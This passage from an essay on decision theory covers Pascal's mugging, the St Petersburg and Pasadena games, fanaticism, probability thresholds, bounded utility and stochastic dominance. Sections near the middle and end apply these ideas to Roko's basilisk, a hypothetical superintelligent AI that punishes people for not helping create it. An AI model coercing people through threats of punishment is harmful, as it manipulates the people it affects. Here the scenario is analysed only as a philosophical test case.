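De Blanc regards the focus on perceptions as perhaps the theorem's most questionable assumption, comparing it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. The theorem does not cover someone who cares about the people the mugger would kill, whom she will never see, though de Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend it. He also mentions avoiding the theorem's conclusion by excluding some computable environments or by using a utility function that no computer can calculate. Using a bounded utility function may be the simplest way to avoid it.

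### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

It doesn't take a theory of all computable hypotheses to make expected value fail. A coin will do. In the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the nth toss, the player wins 2ⁿ units of value. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible outcome contributes exactly 1 to the expected value:

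½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The game's expected value is infinite, even though every possible prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value should therefore pay any finite price for a ticket. Yet half of all games pay only 2, and the chance of winning more than a million is about 1 in 524,000. Nearly all of the expected value comes from outcomes the player will almost certainly never see.

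A player who maximizes expected value will prefer a ticket with infinite expected value to any finite sum. But as with Pascal's wager, this rule doesn't rank the ticket above a half chance of getting it, since both expected values are infinite.

The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, is worse. The coin tossing is the same, but the payoffs alternate between gains and losses. The player wins 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, and wins 8/3 if it comes on the third. In general the payoff has size 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

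1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order, the series adds up to about 0.69. But nothing about the game requires this order. Suppose one takes one gain and then two losses each time:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …

Every outcome still appears exactly once. Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which is half of the original series, so the total is now about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including a negative one. The game has no expected value, so we cannot use expected value to rank it against a sure payoff of a million, a sure loss of a million, or another ticket for the same game.

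### The expected value of the future

No casino could offer either game, because it would need unlimited funds. But Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that anyone deciding what would be morally best may already be playing something like the Pasadena game. The argument is aimed at people who hold that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, that the best outcome has the greatest total value, and that the best option has the highest expected value.

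A simple version starts from the possibility that someone will someday play a Pasadena game with human welfare at stake. If this has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, because mixing the game with anything else still gives an undefined expected value. Wilkinson doesn't think this version is conclusive, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. It may also be reasonable to give every possible outcome some probability without doing the same for every possible way of spreading probability over outcomes.

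The better version concerns space settlement. Suppose that life spreads out into separate clusters, and that the expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Suppose also that each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. Extinction then requires an independent disaster in every cluster, which becomes less likely as they multiply. The total value of the future is roughly proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and is positive if the lives in them are happy and negative if they are miserable. The resulting probabilities resemble those of what Wilkinson calls the Aquila game. Extremely good and extremely bad futures are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly as their size increases that the good ones contribute infinite expected value and the bad ones contribute negative infinity. The total is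 therefore undefined.

The expected value in this model is undefined even though the model gives zero probability to the clusters lasting for an infinite total of years. It is still undefined if happy futures are likelier than miserable ones, as Wilkinson thinks they are. It is also undefined if some cosmic event might destroy every cluster at once, as long as there is some probability that no such event is possible.

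If Wilkinson is right, expected value alone cannot show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

One reply is that the future's value must have some finite ceiling, even if nobody knows what it is. A ceiling would restore an expected value, but probably not a usable one, because the answer would depend mostly on where one put the ceiling. Toby Ord notes that distributions of this kind are very sensitive to whether the upper limit is infinity or something like 10¹⁰⁰.

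Wilkinson prefers to repair expected value. An earlier proposal by Colyvan lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averages the differences between them. It correctly implies that saving the child is better, since every outcome improves by the same amount, but it gives no answer when an act changes the chance of extinction. Wilkinson's favoured method trims equal shares of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as the trimmed shares shrink to zero. For a symmetrical Aquila game, the two sides cancel and the value is zero. A version that compares two options at a time can also evaluate acts that change the chance of extinction.

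With this repair, if the future is more likely to be good than bad in the model, any increase in the probability that it happens, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. For the donor choosing between a sure rescue and a long shot, it would no longer matter whether the chance was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁹. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value will have this result. People who care only about total value must therefore apparently choose between a theory that ranks nothing and one in which tiny probabilities outweigh everything else, unless they become sensitive to risk or reject the model.

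### Giving infinite sums a size

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, offers a different repair. Ordinary mathematics uses one symbol, +∞, for every sum that grows without limit. Ord replaces it with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of many sizes.

A hyperreal number can be represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. To evaluate an endless sum, Ord takes the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, so the sum is 2ω, twice as large.

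He applies this to the St Petersburg game by taking the prizes in order of size. There is no prize of 1, so the running total of expected value starts at 0. It rises to 1 at a prize of 2, to 2 at a prize of 4 and to 3 at a prize of 8. This sequence represents the logarithm of ω to base 2, rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of a ticket is worth half as much as a ticket, as one would hope.

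But if Ord had added up the contributions toss by toss, the totals would have been 1, 2, 3, …, and the same ticket would have been worth ω. He acknowledges this and suggests that future versions might sum over probability, from the worst outcome to the best. Some sums that swing back and forth remain unsettled. For example, the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … may be positive or negative, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. It is also odd to value a ticket at an infinite amount when it is certain to pay a finite one. Anyone who gave up a guaranteed good of that infinite value for a ticket would be sure to regret it. Ord's best guess is that we should abandon the principle that rules out such trades.

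The technique weakens one argument for limiting utility, that unlimited utilities produce sums nobody can compare. It does not give Pascal a reason to refuse Bostrom's mugger, because the mugger offers a finite reward. Ord says that his theory is fanatical about infinite goods, and suspects that the solution lies in how much morality can demand. Perhaps the long shot is better, but people are sometimes permitted to choose the worse option.

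### A hundred good trades

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Some philosophers argue that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it, despite the problems it seems to have.

Suppose a person is certain to get a good with a value of 1, perhaps one life saved. Someone offers her a trade that multiplies the value by 10 and the probability by 0.9. She accepts, and then gets an offer on the same terms again.

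| Trades accepted | Probability | Value if it pays off | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 35% | 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ |

Each trade looks excellent, since refusing ten times as much good because the chance of getting it falls by a tenth would seem overcautious. Yet after 100 trades she has swapped a certainty for a chance of about 1 in 38,000. After 328 trades, her chance is below 10⁻¹⁵, the probability in the donor's long shot. If each trade improves her position, and a series of improvements leaves her better off than when she started, then she is better off with a near certainty of getting nothing than with the guaranteed good she had at first.

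Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with a story about a dying person. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to swap her ticket for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work. She makes 50,000 trades in an hour, ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

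There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

- **Recklessness** accepts the conclusion. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is a finite payoff so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity** refuses one of the trades. At some point a slight reduction in probability is so bad that no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for it. This has to be true no matter how strictly one defines "slight".
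- **Intransitivity** accepts every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. A can then be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Someone who maximizes expected value will be reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Without a limit, for any probability p, there is a payoff worth more than 1/p times a given sure good, so a chance p of that payoff has the higher expected value. Now suppose there is a limit, and she already has a sure good worth 95 per cent of the maximum. A 90 per cent chance of even the best possible good is worth only 90 per cent of the maximum, so she should refuse the trade.

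Timidity may be reasonable about a single person's happiness, but it's harder to believe about other people's lives. It implies that after someone has saved a great many people, saving ten times as many more adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, since further years of misery don't seem to matter less when there have already been many. They also argue that timid theories require extreme aversion to risk and still recommend some strange long shots. Reckless theories have problems too, such as giving infinite payoffs overriding importance. Someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility may have to act recklessly if she gives a reckless theory any credence at all.

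### Distant galaxies and ancient India

The trades make fanaticism hard to avoid but don't show that refusing one of them is a mistake. To argue that it is, Beckstead and Thomas appeal to events nobody can influence. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) presents the reasoning in a general form, and the trades above provide numbers for it.

Suppose one option creates nine happy lives in 90 per cent of cases, and a second creates one happy life in the other 10 per cent. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen, one happy life will also exist in a distant galaxy in the 90 per cent of cases where the first option succeeds. With that life included, the first option gives a 90 per cent chance of ten lives, and the second gives one life for certain. If the distant life should make no difference to the ranking, then a 90 per cent chance of ten lives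 is better than one life for certain. This is the first trade, and the same method supports the rest.

Someone who refuses a trade must let her choices depend on what happens in places she cannot affect. Wilkinson raises a similar objection in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, using events in ancient Egypt. A donor who refused the trade would have to study Egyptian history before deciding whether to fund malaria prevention or a long shot.

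She might reply that known facts about the past make no difference to her. Wilkinson's Indology objection shows that she still has a problem if she is uncertain about the past. Suppose she doesn't know how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained. Her safe option adds 1 unit to the world's total value, and her risky one adds N units with a tiny probability p. She can ask how likely each option is to bring the total up to a given level.

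The safe option makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by no more than 1. The risky one can make the difference if it would fall short by anything up to N, though it succeeds only with probability p. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach the level if

p × P(shortfall of up to N) ≥ P(shortfall of up to 1)

If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, with enough probability on extreme values, and N is large enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost any decision theory then implies that she should prefer the risky option. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley and learned the actual figure, she would prefer the safe option, whatever the figure was.

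This is a serious difficulty for an anti-fanatic, but it arises only if her uncertainty about the past is so wide that extreme values carry substantial weight. She may reasonably doubt that her uncertainty about Bronze Age welfare is that wide.

### Russell's reply

The argument from distant galaxies relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options doesn't change which is better. Russell makes the more basic objection that this principle leads to a contradiction, which he shows using the St Petersburg game.

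Let W be a St Petersburg lottery for happy lives, which gives 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Let X and Y be lotteries that each give one life fewer than W at every probability (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than X and Y. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

Russell now supposes that all the lotteries use the same sequence of coin tosses, plus one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives twice the outcome of W, minus 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each lottery's probabilities remain as described above, but X and Y together now always give twice the outcome of W. For example, if W gives 4 lives, one of them gives 1 and the other gives 7, for a total of 8, the same as two copies of W. So Separability implies that one arrangement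 is better than another that always produces the same number of lives.

Therefore Separability is false, or else something matters besides the number of happy lives. Either way, the argument for fanaticism needs different support. Russell finds that the principle behind the Indology objection is also inconsistent with fanaticism. Suppose someone who maximizes unbounded expected value compares two independent St Petersburg tickets and regards them as equally good. Once she learns what finite prize the first has won, she will prefer the second, whatever that prize is, because the second's expected value is infinite. So she already knows how she will rank the tickets after learning more, yet she does not rank them that way now. This is the same charge brought against the anti-fanatic in the Indology objection.

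A fanatic can respond by limiting these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which include all the devil's trades. Russell agrees that restricted principles, with stronger assumptions elsewhere, can still support fanaticism. The response is fair, but it gives up some of the argument's appeal. Separability was persuasive because it seemed absurd that a distant galaxy should ever matter, and the fanatic must now admit that it sometimes does. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, but he finds every consistent view in this area very strange. The arguments so far seem to support that assessment more strongly than they support paying the mugger.

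### The basilisk as a mugging

Both muggings are older than Roko's post, so any comparison with the basilisk is an inference. They have the same structure as the Pascalian argument for complying, which relies on the negative form of fanaticism, the view that a certain loss is better than a tiny chance of some much larger one. Roko did not need fanaticism, since his own probability estimate was not tiny. If someone who accepts the Pascalian argument also counts every other conceivable agent with unlimited power to reward or punish, she may find, as in de Blanc's results, that neither complying nor refusing has an expected value. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* also distinguishes threats from promises. A firm policy of ignoring blackmail works against a mugger who threatens people but not against Bostrom's, who offers a reward. The basilisk is a threat too, though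 a fanatic would still worry about the tiny chance that the AI would punish people regardless of such a policy.

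## Rules that limit the influence of tiny probabilities

Someone who can't find a mistake in the arithmetic of Pascal's mugger can still refuse him if she changes how she makes decisions. She might ignore tiny probabilities, or limit how good or bad an outcome can be. She might become more sceptical of anyone who claims enormous influence. Or she might stop ranking options by expected value and reject an option only when another is better in a much stricter sense. Each of these changes justifies refusing the mugger in at least some versions of the case, but each also has awkward consequences in cases without a mugger.

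### Treating small probabilities as zero

A threshold rule treats probabilities below a set level as zero and maximizes expected utility over the remaining outcomes. Monton (2019) holds in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should do this however good or bad the improbable outcomes would be. N. J. J. Smith defends a version in which a person may ignore such outcomes but doesn't have to.

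In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a trillion, the promise is worth nothing to him, however large it is. To succeed, the mugger would have to convince him that the chance is at least one in a trillion.

Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility will very probably, and needlessly, end up poor and close to death in cases like the St Petersburg game and the mugging. This is hard to deny, but it is difficult to find a rule that prevents it without causing problems in other cases.

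One problem is where to put the threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* objects that any particular level seems arbitrary. This is a bigger problem here than it is for speed limits, which are also arbitrary but work well enough. A driver who goes slightly over the limit is only slightly less safe, whereas a long shot loses all its value as soon as its probability falls below the threshold. The donor's 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives counts for 1,000 expected lives if her threshold is 10⁻¹⁶, but for nothing if it is 10⁻¹⁴.

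### Dividing one outcome into many

The simplest threshold rule is applied to each outcome separately, so its results depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a bridge has a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapsing this year, and an engineer ignores anything less likely than one in a million. She should worry about a collapse. But a year has 525,600 minutes, and the chance of a collapse in any particular minute is only about 1 in 500 million. If she counts a collapse in each minute as a separate outcome, she will ignore all of them. If she also divided the outcome in which the bridge survives, by the exact sequence of cars crossing it, she would have no outcomes left to consider.

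A more careful version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, avoids this. The engineer ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a fixed share of the probability at each end. The collapses are all at the bad end and have a total probability of 1 in 1,000, so she ignores at most the worst of them, with a total probability of one in a million. Wilkinson's repair of expected value also ignores a share at both ends, but that share shrinks to zero.

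### Taking the same risk many times

Small risks add up. Suppose a driver makes two trips a day for 68 years, about 50,000 in all, and leaving off her seat belt adds a one-in-ten-million chance of death to each trip. With a threshold of one in a million, she treats the added risk as zero every time and never bothers with the belt. Her chance of dying as a result at some point is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005

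This is about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times her threshold. If 50 million people drive this way, about 250,000 of them will die because they weren't wearing a seat belt, even though each risk they took was small enough to ignore under the rule.

The driver could instead choose a policy for all her trips at once. The combined risk would then be well above the threshold, and she would wear the belt. However, the threshold rule gives her no reason to group the trips, and under the same rule she would leave the belt off if she considered each trip separately. Yoaav Isaacs objects that people who neglect small probabilities can end up accepting very high risks for very small rewards.

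Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that we should judge a decision as part of the series it belongs to. When considering a long series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. This is a good argument for wearing seat belts but a much weaker one for paying muggers, because even if Pascal accepted an offer like the mugger's every second for a century, he would have only about one chance in three million of ever collecting. A person can therefore reject the threshold rule for repeated risks without accepting that very unlikely bets eventually succeed.

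### Free improvements and money pumps

Suppose two vaccines are identical, except that one also protects against a disease that the patient has a one-in-ten-million chance of catching. That vaccine is never worse and might be better, so the patient ought to prefer it. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, she would regard the two as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Isaacs for the general objection that such threshold rules can violate dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. The patient could use the ignored probability to break ties, but she would still choose the less protective vaccine if it were a penny cheaper, because the two would no longer be tied.

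Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes related problems with excluding improbable states. A person who excludes them doesn't care whether an excluded risk becomes much smaller or the harm it involves becomes much worse. She also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds. With the same threshold, she would refuse to pay a penny for a 1-in-2-million chance of a trillion dollars.

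Another objection is that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave a person with what she had at the start but less money. Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who will trade A for C and C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that discounters are vulnerable because they violate Independence, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, Independence holds that a gamble improves if one of its prizes is replaced by a better one at the same probability. In an example from *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, a coin toss decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. The gamble gets better if the Freedonia trip comes with extra spending money.

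A threshold rule violates this. Suppose a donor ignores chances below one in a million. She prefers a research project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million lives to a rescue that will certainly save one. Now suppose a fund will pay for whichever she chooses, but there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the fund exists. The research now has a 1-in-10-million chance of success, which she counts as zero, so she prefers the rescue, which still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a life.

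If she starts with the research, she will pay a small fee to switch to the rescue. Then she learns whether the fund exists. If it does, she prefers the research again and pays another fee to switch back, so she has paid twice to end up where she started. If it doesn't, neither project will happen, and she has paid the first fee for nothing.

She can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. The best plan by her own rule is to switch to the rescue and stay there. But if the fund turns out to exist, she will have to give up 1,000 expected lives for one, even though she will then think this is a mistake. Kosonen considers various ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the money pump for Independence makes discounting less plausible.

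Fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on very modest assumptions, fanaticism requires people to prefer some gambles, such as a St Petersburg ticket, to every one of their possible outcomes. People with these preferences will sometimes make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another available series, and will sometimes pay to avoid information. Money pumps are therefore a better argument for a theory that avoids both problems, such as expected utility with a limit on utility, than for fanaticism.

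### Putting a limit on utility

Utility is bounded if it has an upper and a lower limit. Let M be the distance between these limits, and p the probability of a scenario.

What happens in a scenario with probability p can change an act's utility in that scenario by at most M, and therefore its expected utility by at most pM.

Suppose losing his wallet would lower Pascal's utility by 1 unit, and M, the upper limit on the utility he can gain, is a billion units. If the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the promise is worth at most one ten-millionth of a unit, however many happy days it includes. At that probability, Pascal should hand over his wallet only if M is more than 10 quadrillion.

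In effect, someone considering a precaution that means giving up an amount of value c can ignore any scenario with a probability below c/M. This differs from a threshold rule because the cutoff falls as c falls. An improvement that requires giving up nothing is always worth having, and a seat belt may be worth the second it takes to fasten. Dividing the bridge's possible collapse by the minute in which it might happen makes no difference, because the minutes' contributions add up to the same total. The theory also satisfies Independence.

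In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque for any finite amount. Taking the million would be reasonable, because money can do only so much for one person.

Other people's lives are harder to fit. Suppose a donor gives saving n lives a utility of

U(n) = n / (n + 1 billion)

This value can never reach 1. The first life saved is worth about a billionth, and the donor's long shot, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives, is worth less than 10⁻¹⁵. The sure rescue is therefore worth about a million times more, and would still be worth more if the long shot could save 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

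After nine billion lives have been saved, saving one more adds only about a hundredth as much utility as saving the first did. It is hard to explain to the next person why his life matters less because other people are safe.

The formula also makes her timid near the limit. She should prefer saving 100 billion lives for certain to a 99 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰. If she evaluates deaths by the same formula with a minus sign, she becomes reckless. She should prefer a 99 per cent chance of 10¹⁰⁰ deaths, with a 1 per cent chance of none, to the certainty of 100 billion deaths.

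She can't avoid this by raising the limit. If she replaces the billion in the formula with 10³⁰, lives count almost equally up to any number she is likely to encounter, but the long shot is again worth about 1,000 times as much as the sure rescue. Any limit low enough to make the long shot worth less than the sure rescue also makes lives count unequally well before 10¹⁸.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts another objection from Kacper Kowalczyk, which one can illustrate with a billion people who have a fatal disease. One drug is certain to cure exactly one of them, chosen at random. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of curing them all and, if it worked, would leave them slightly healthier than the first drug would. Each patient has the same chance of a cure either way, so they all prefer the second drug. But by the donor's original formula, the first drug has about twice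 the expected utility, so she would choose it for them against their unanimous preference.

Someone could side with the patients without becoming a fanatic, for example by maximizing expected average welfare with a limit on how well or badly off any one person can be. But she would then no longer share the donor's aim of maximizing the total number of lives saved.

### A penalty for claims of influence

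In response to Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior. The mugger claims that one person's decision about five dollars will determine the fate of N others. In such a situation, almost everyone is one of the N, so a person with no special reason to think she is the exception should start with a probability of about 1/N that she is. Yudkowsky examined this "leverage penalty" in his post "Pascal's Muggle" (2013).

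The penalty exactly offsets the size of the mugger's threat, because N lives multiplied by a probability of 1/N is one expected life. The implausibility of magical powers reduces this further. Adding another arrow to 3↑↑↑↑3 makes no difference. Hanson's suggestion gives Pascal the kind of prior that description length could not provide, and a reason for it. It doesn't directly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers an enormous number of happy days to Pascal alone. To deal with him, one would have to count days instead of people.

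The trouble comes when the mugger has evidence. In Yudkowsky's post he backs up his claim with a spectacular display of power, and his victim replies that it isn't nearly enough. Given her prior, she is right. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to a simple rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is at least one chance in a trillion that she would see such a display because of a delusion or a hoax. Then the likelihood ratio is at most a trillion, or 10¹². Setting aside every other reason to doubt him, her odds would be:

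| People affected | Odds before the display | Odds after it, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 1 in favour |
| 10¹² | 1 to 10¹² | even |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 to 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ to 1 against |
| 10³⁰ | 1 to 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ to 1 against |

Seeing the display again wouldn't help much, because a delusion that could produce it once could probably do so twice. With 3↑↑↑↑3 people at stake, nothing she could experience in a lifetime would be enough to convince her, because the chance that random misfirings in her brain had produced all her experiences would be far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. So a person who really could save that many people would never find out, and would die believing the mugger was a fraud.

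She might still have to pay the mugger. In the last row of the table, her probability that he is telling the truth is 10⁻¹⁸ and 10³⁰ lives are at stake, so paying saves an expected 10¹² lives. The penalty is an improvement because it stops the mugger from gaining anything by naming a larger number, but once she has some evidence, a tiny probability can still determine what she does.

The rule also applies to claims unrelated to muggers. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) cites Bostrom's estimate that civilization originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that future depends on the roughly ten billion people alive today, the rule gives each of them a starting probability of about 10⁻⁴² of being in such an influential group. No astronomical observation could provide enough evidence to overcome this, so they would have to conclude that something will prevent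 such a future. It seems wrong for a rule designed for muggers' claims to settle an astronomical question regardless of the evidence.

### Comparing the chances of reaching each level

Tarsney instead starts from stochastic dominance, a principle much weaker than maximizing expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays nothing on heads, so it isn't better in every case. But both tickets have a half chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2, so the tails ticket dominates.

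It is hard to think of a reason to choose a dominated option, and Tarsney knows of no widely discussed philosophical or economic theory of how people ought to choose that allows it. He also proposes, more boldly, that a person may choose any option that no alternative dominates. This looks far too permissive. It would allow someone to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first is slightly more likely to save somebody.

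However, a person who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about the value her choice doesn't affect. Suppose she can do nothing, or take a gamble with a half chance of saving two people and a half chance of causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates. Now suppose the rest of the world contains value equivalent to some whole number of lives, and each number around 500 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being correct. Saving two people would raise the chance that the overall total is at least 500 by 2 in 1,000, and causing one death would lower it by 1 in 1,000. Since each outcome has a half chance, the gamble raises that chance by 1 in 2,000.

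The gamble helps if the rest of the world comes to 498 or 499 and she wins, which has a probability of 2/1,000 × ½, or 1 in 1,000. It hurts if the rest of the world comes to exactly 500 and she loses, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching 500. If it also raises the chance of reaching every other level, it dominates.

This requires the probabilities of neighbouring totals to be reasonably similar, even for very high and very low totals. If there were a lowest possible total, for instance, doing nothing would be certain to reach it, while the gamble might fall short. In this example, it is enough for the probability to change by no more than a factor of two across any span of three lives.

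Tarsney considers a person who is 95 per cent sure that the total for the rest of the world is within 500 lives of her central estimate. The person can take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and some chance of saving people. Tarsney calculates how closely the results match expected value for her.

| Lives she might save | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
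|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | about 0.30% |

The two standards are nearly the same for the modest gamble, but for the more extreme one, the chance has to be about 12 times higher before she is required to take it.

The difference is much greater for long shots. Let S be the width of the narrowest range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true total. Near the middle of the distribution, saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching a given total by roughly 1/S. A long shot with probability p can't raise that chance by more than p, however many lives it might save. If p is well below 1/S, the sure rescue is more likely to reach some totals, so the long shot doesn't dominate it. If S is a billion lives, the cut-off is around 10⁻⁹.

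Wilkinson's Indology objection uses the same comparison. In that objection, the donor's uncertainty about the past is wide enough to make a given long shot dominate. Tarsney calculates how wide that uncertainty must be.

The principle also deals well with some infinite cases. Other things being equal, a 10 per cent chance of heaven dominates a 1 per cent chance, though both have infinite expected value. Under the principle, someone may decline a St Petersburg ticket in favour of a sure 100, but if she has to choose between two such tickets, she must take the one that pays 1 more at every toss.

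### Does it matter what happens in other galaxies?

On Tarsney's view, whether a person must take a risk can depend on how uncertain she is about beings in distant galaxies whom she will never affect. Tarsney accepts this and tries to make it seem less strange with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe. It seems reasonable for Methuselah to choose either 100 more years of happy life for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 more.

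Now suppose he also has a box that will later add a random number of happy years to his life or subtract them, often thousands. Choosing the sure 100 years no longer guarantees him a total of 100 happy years. The gamble gives him a better chance of getting at least 100, and of reaching any other total he might care about. It now seems clear that he should gamble, even though the box has nothing to do with his choice.

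The example is persuasive for Methuselah because he will live through the total himself. But a donor who sees her task as helping the people in front of her may not see the rest of the universe as part of what she is choosing. Tarsney's argument applies to her even if she is not a pure utilitarian, but only if the total value in the world counts for something in her choices. The universe may also be infinite, in which case the argument requires a way to compare infinite totals, and there is no agreed method. Tarsney replies that infinite worlds are at least as serious a problem for expected value.

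### Where the threshold falls

This theory is attractive partly because nobody has to pick a threshold. The cut-off follows from how uncertain a person is about the rest of the world. It therefore matters how uncertain she should be, and Tarsney regards a billion lives as a conservative figure for this uncertainty.

The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, and cosmologists cited by Tarsney estimate that the whole universe is at least several times larger, with no known upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 10¹² galaxies and that one in a thousand has at some point contained a population as large as all the humans who have ever lived, about 10¹¹. That comes to 10²⁰ lives. Someone who doesn't know this number to within a factor of two, or doesn't know whether those lives are happy, is uncertain about roughly 10²⁰ lives' worth of value.

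With uncertainty that wide, if the probabilities of extreme totals fall off gradually, Tarsney's results imply that the long shot dominates the sure rescue at a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and that the sure rescue dominates at 10⁻¹⁹. The donor must therefore choose based on the difference between two probabilities she can't tell apart, as she did when she maximized expected value. She would still be free, though, to refuse a 10⁻³⁰ chance of creating 10⁵² lives.

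Tarsney anticipates that the theory may require people to accept gambles that seem Pascalian. He thinks this would be a discovery rather than a reason to reject the theory, because the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. This is a fair defense of dominance, but it means that the theory protects people from long shots only to the extent that they are confident about how much value the universe contains.

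Even when the theory permits Pascal to keep his wallet, it also permits him to hand it over. Because it doesn't require his choices to be consistent with one another, as Independence would, he might make a series of permitted choices that leaves him worse off. Kosonen notes that much of the discussion of money-pump arguments for Independence also applies to other views that violate it.

### The rules and the basilisk

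These rules are meant for probabilities much smaller than Roko's estimate of 1 in 500, which a threshold rule would exclude only if the threshold were absurdly high. Someone who puts the probability at 10⁻¹⁵ could ignore the basilisk with a threshold of one in a trillion. But there are countless possible designs for a superintelligent AI, so the result again depends on how outcomes are divided. A critic can make the probability of each design negligible by listing them separately, and a defender can reply that the chance of some AI punishing people may not be negligible. Tail discounting blocks the critic's approach because it adds up the probabilities of all the worst outcomes before ignoring any.

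If utility is bounded, the storyteller cannot offset a low probability by making the torture worse. Suppose losing her disposable income costs a person 1 unit and the most she can lose is a million units. Complying is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of punishment by more than one in a million. She can refuse if that chance is 10⁻¹⁵, whatever the AI threatens, but the limit does not rule out complying if it is 1 in 500. A limit is also easier to defend here than in the donor's case, because the suffering at stake is her own.

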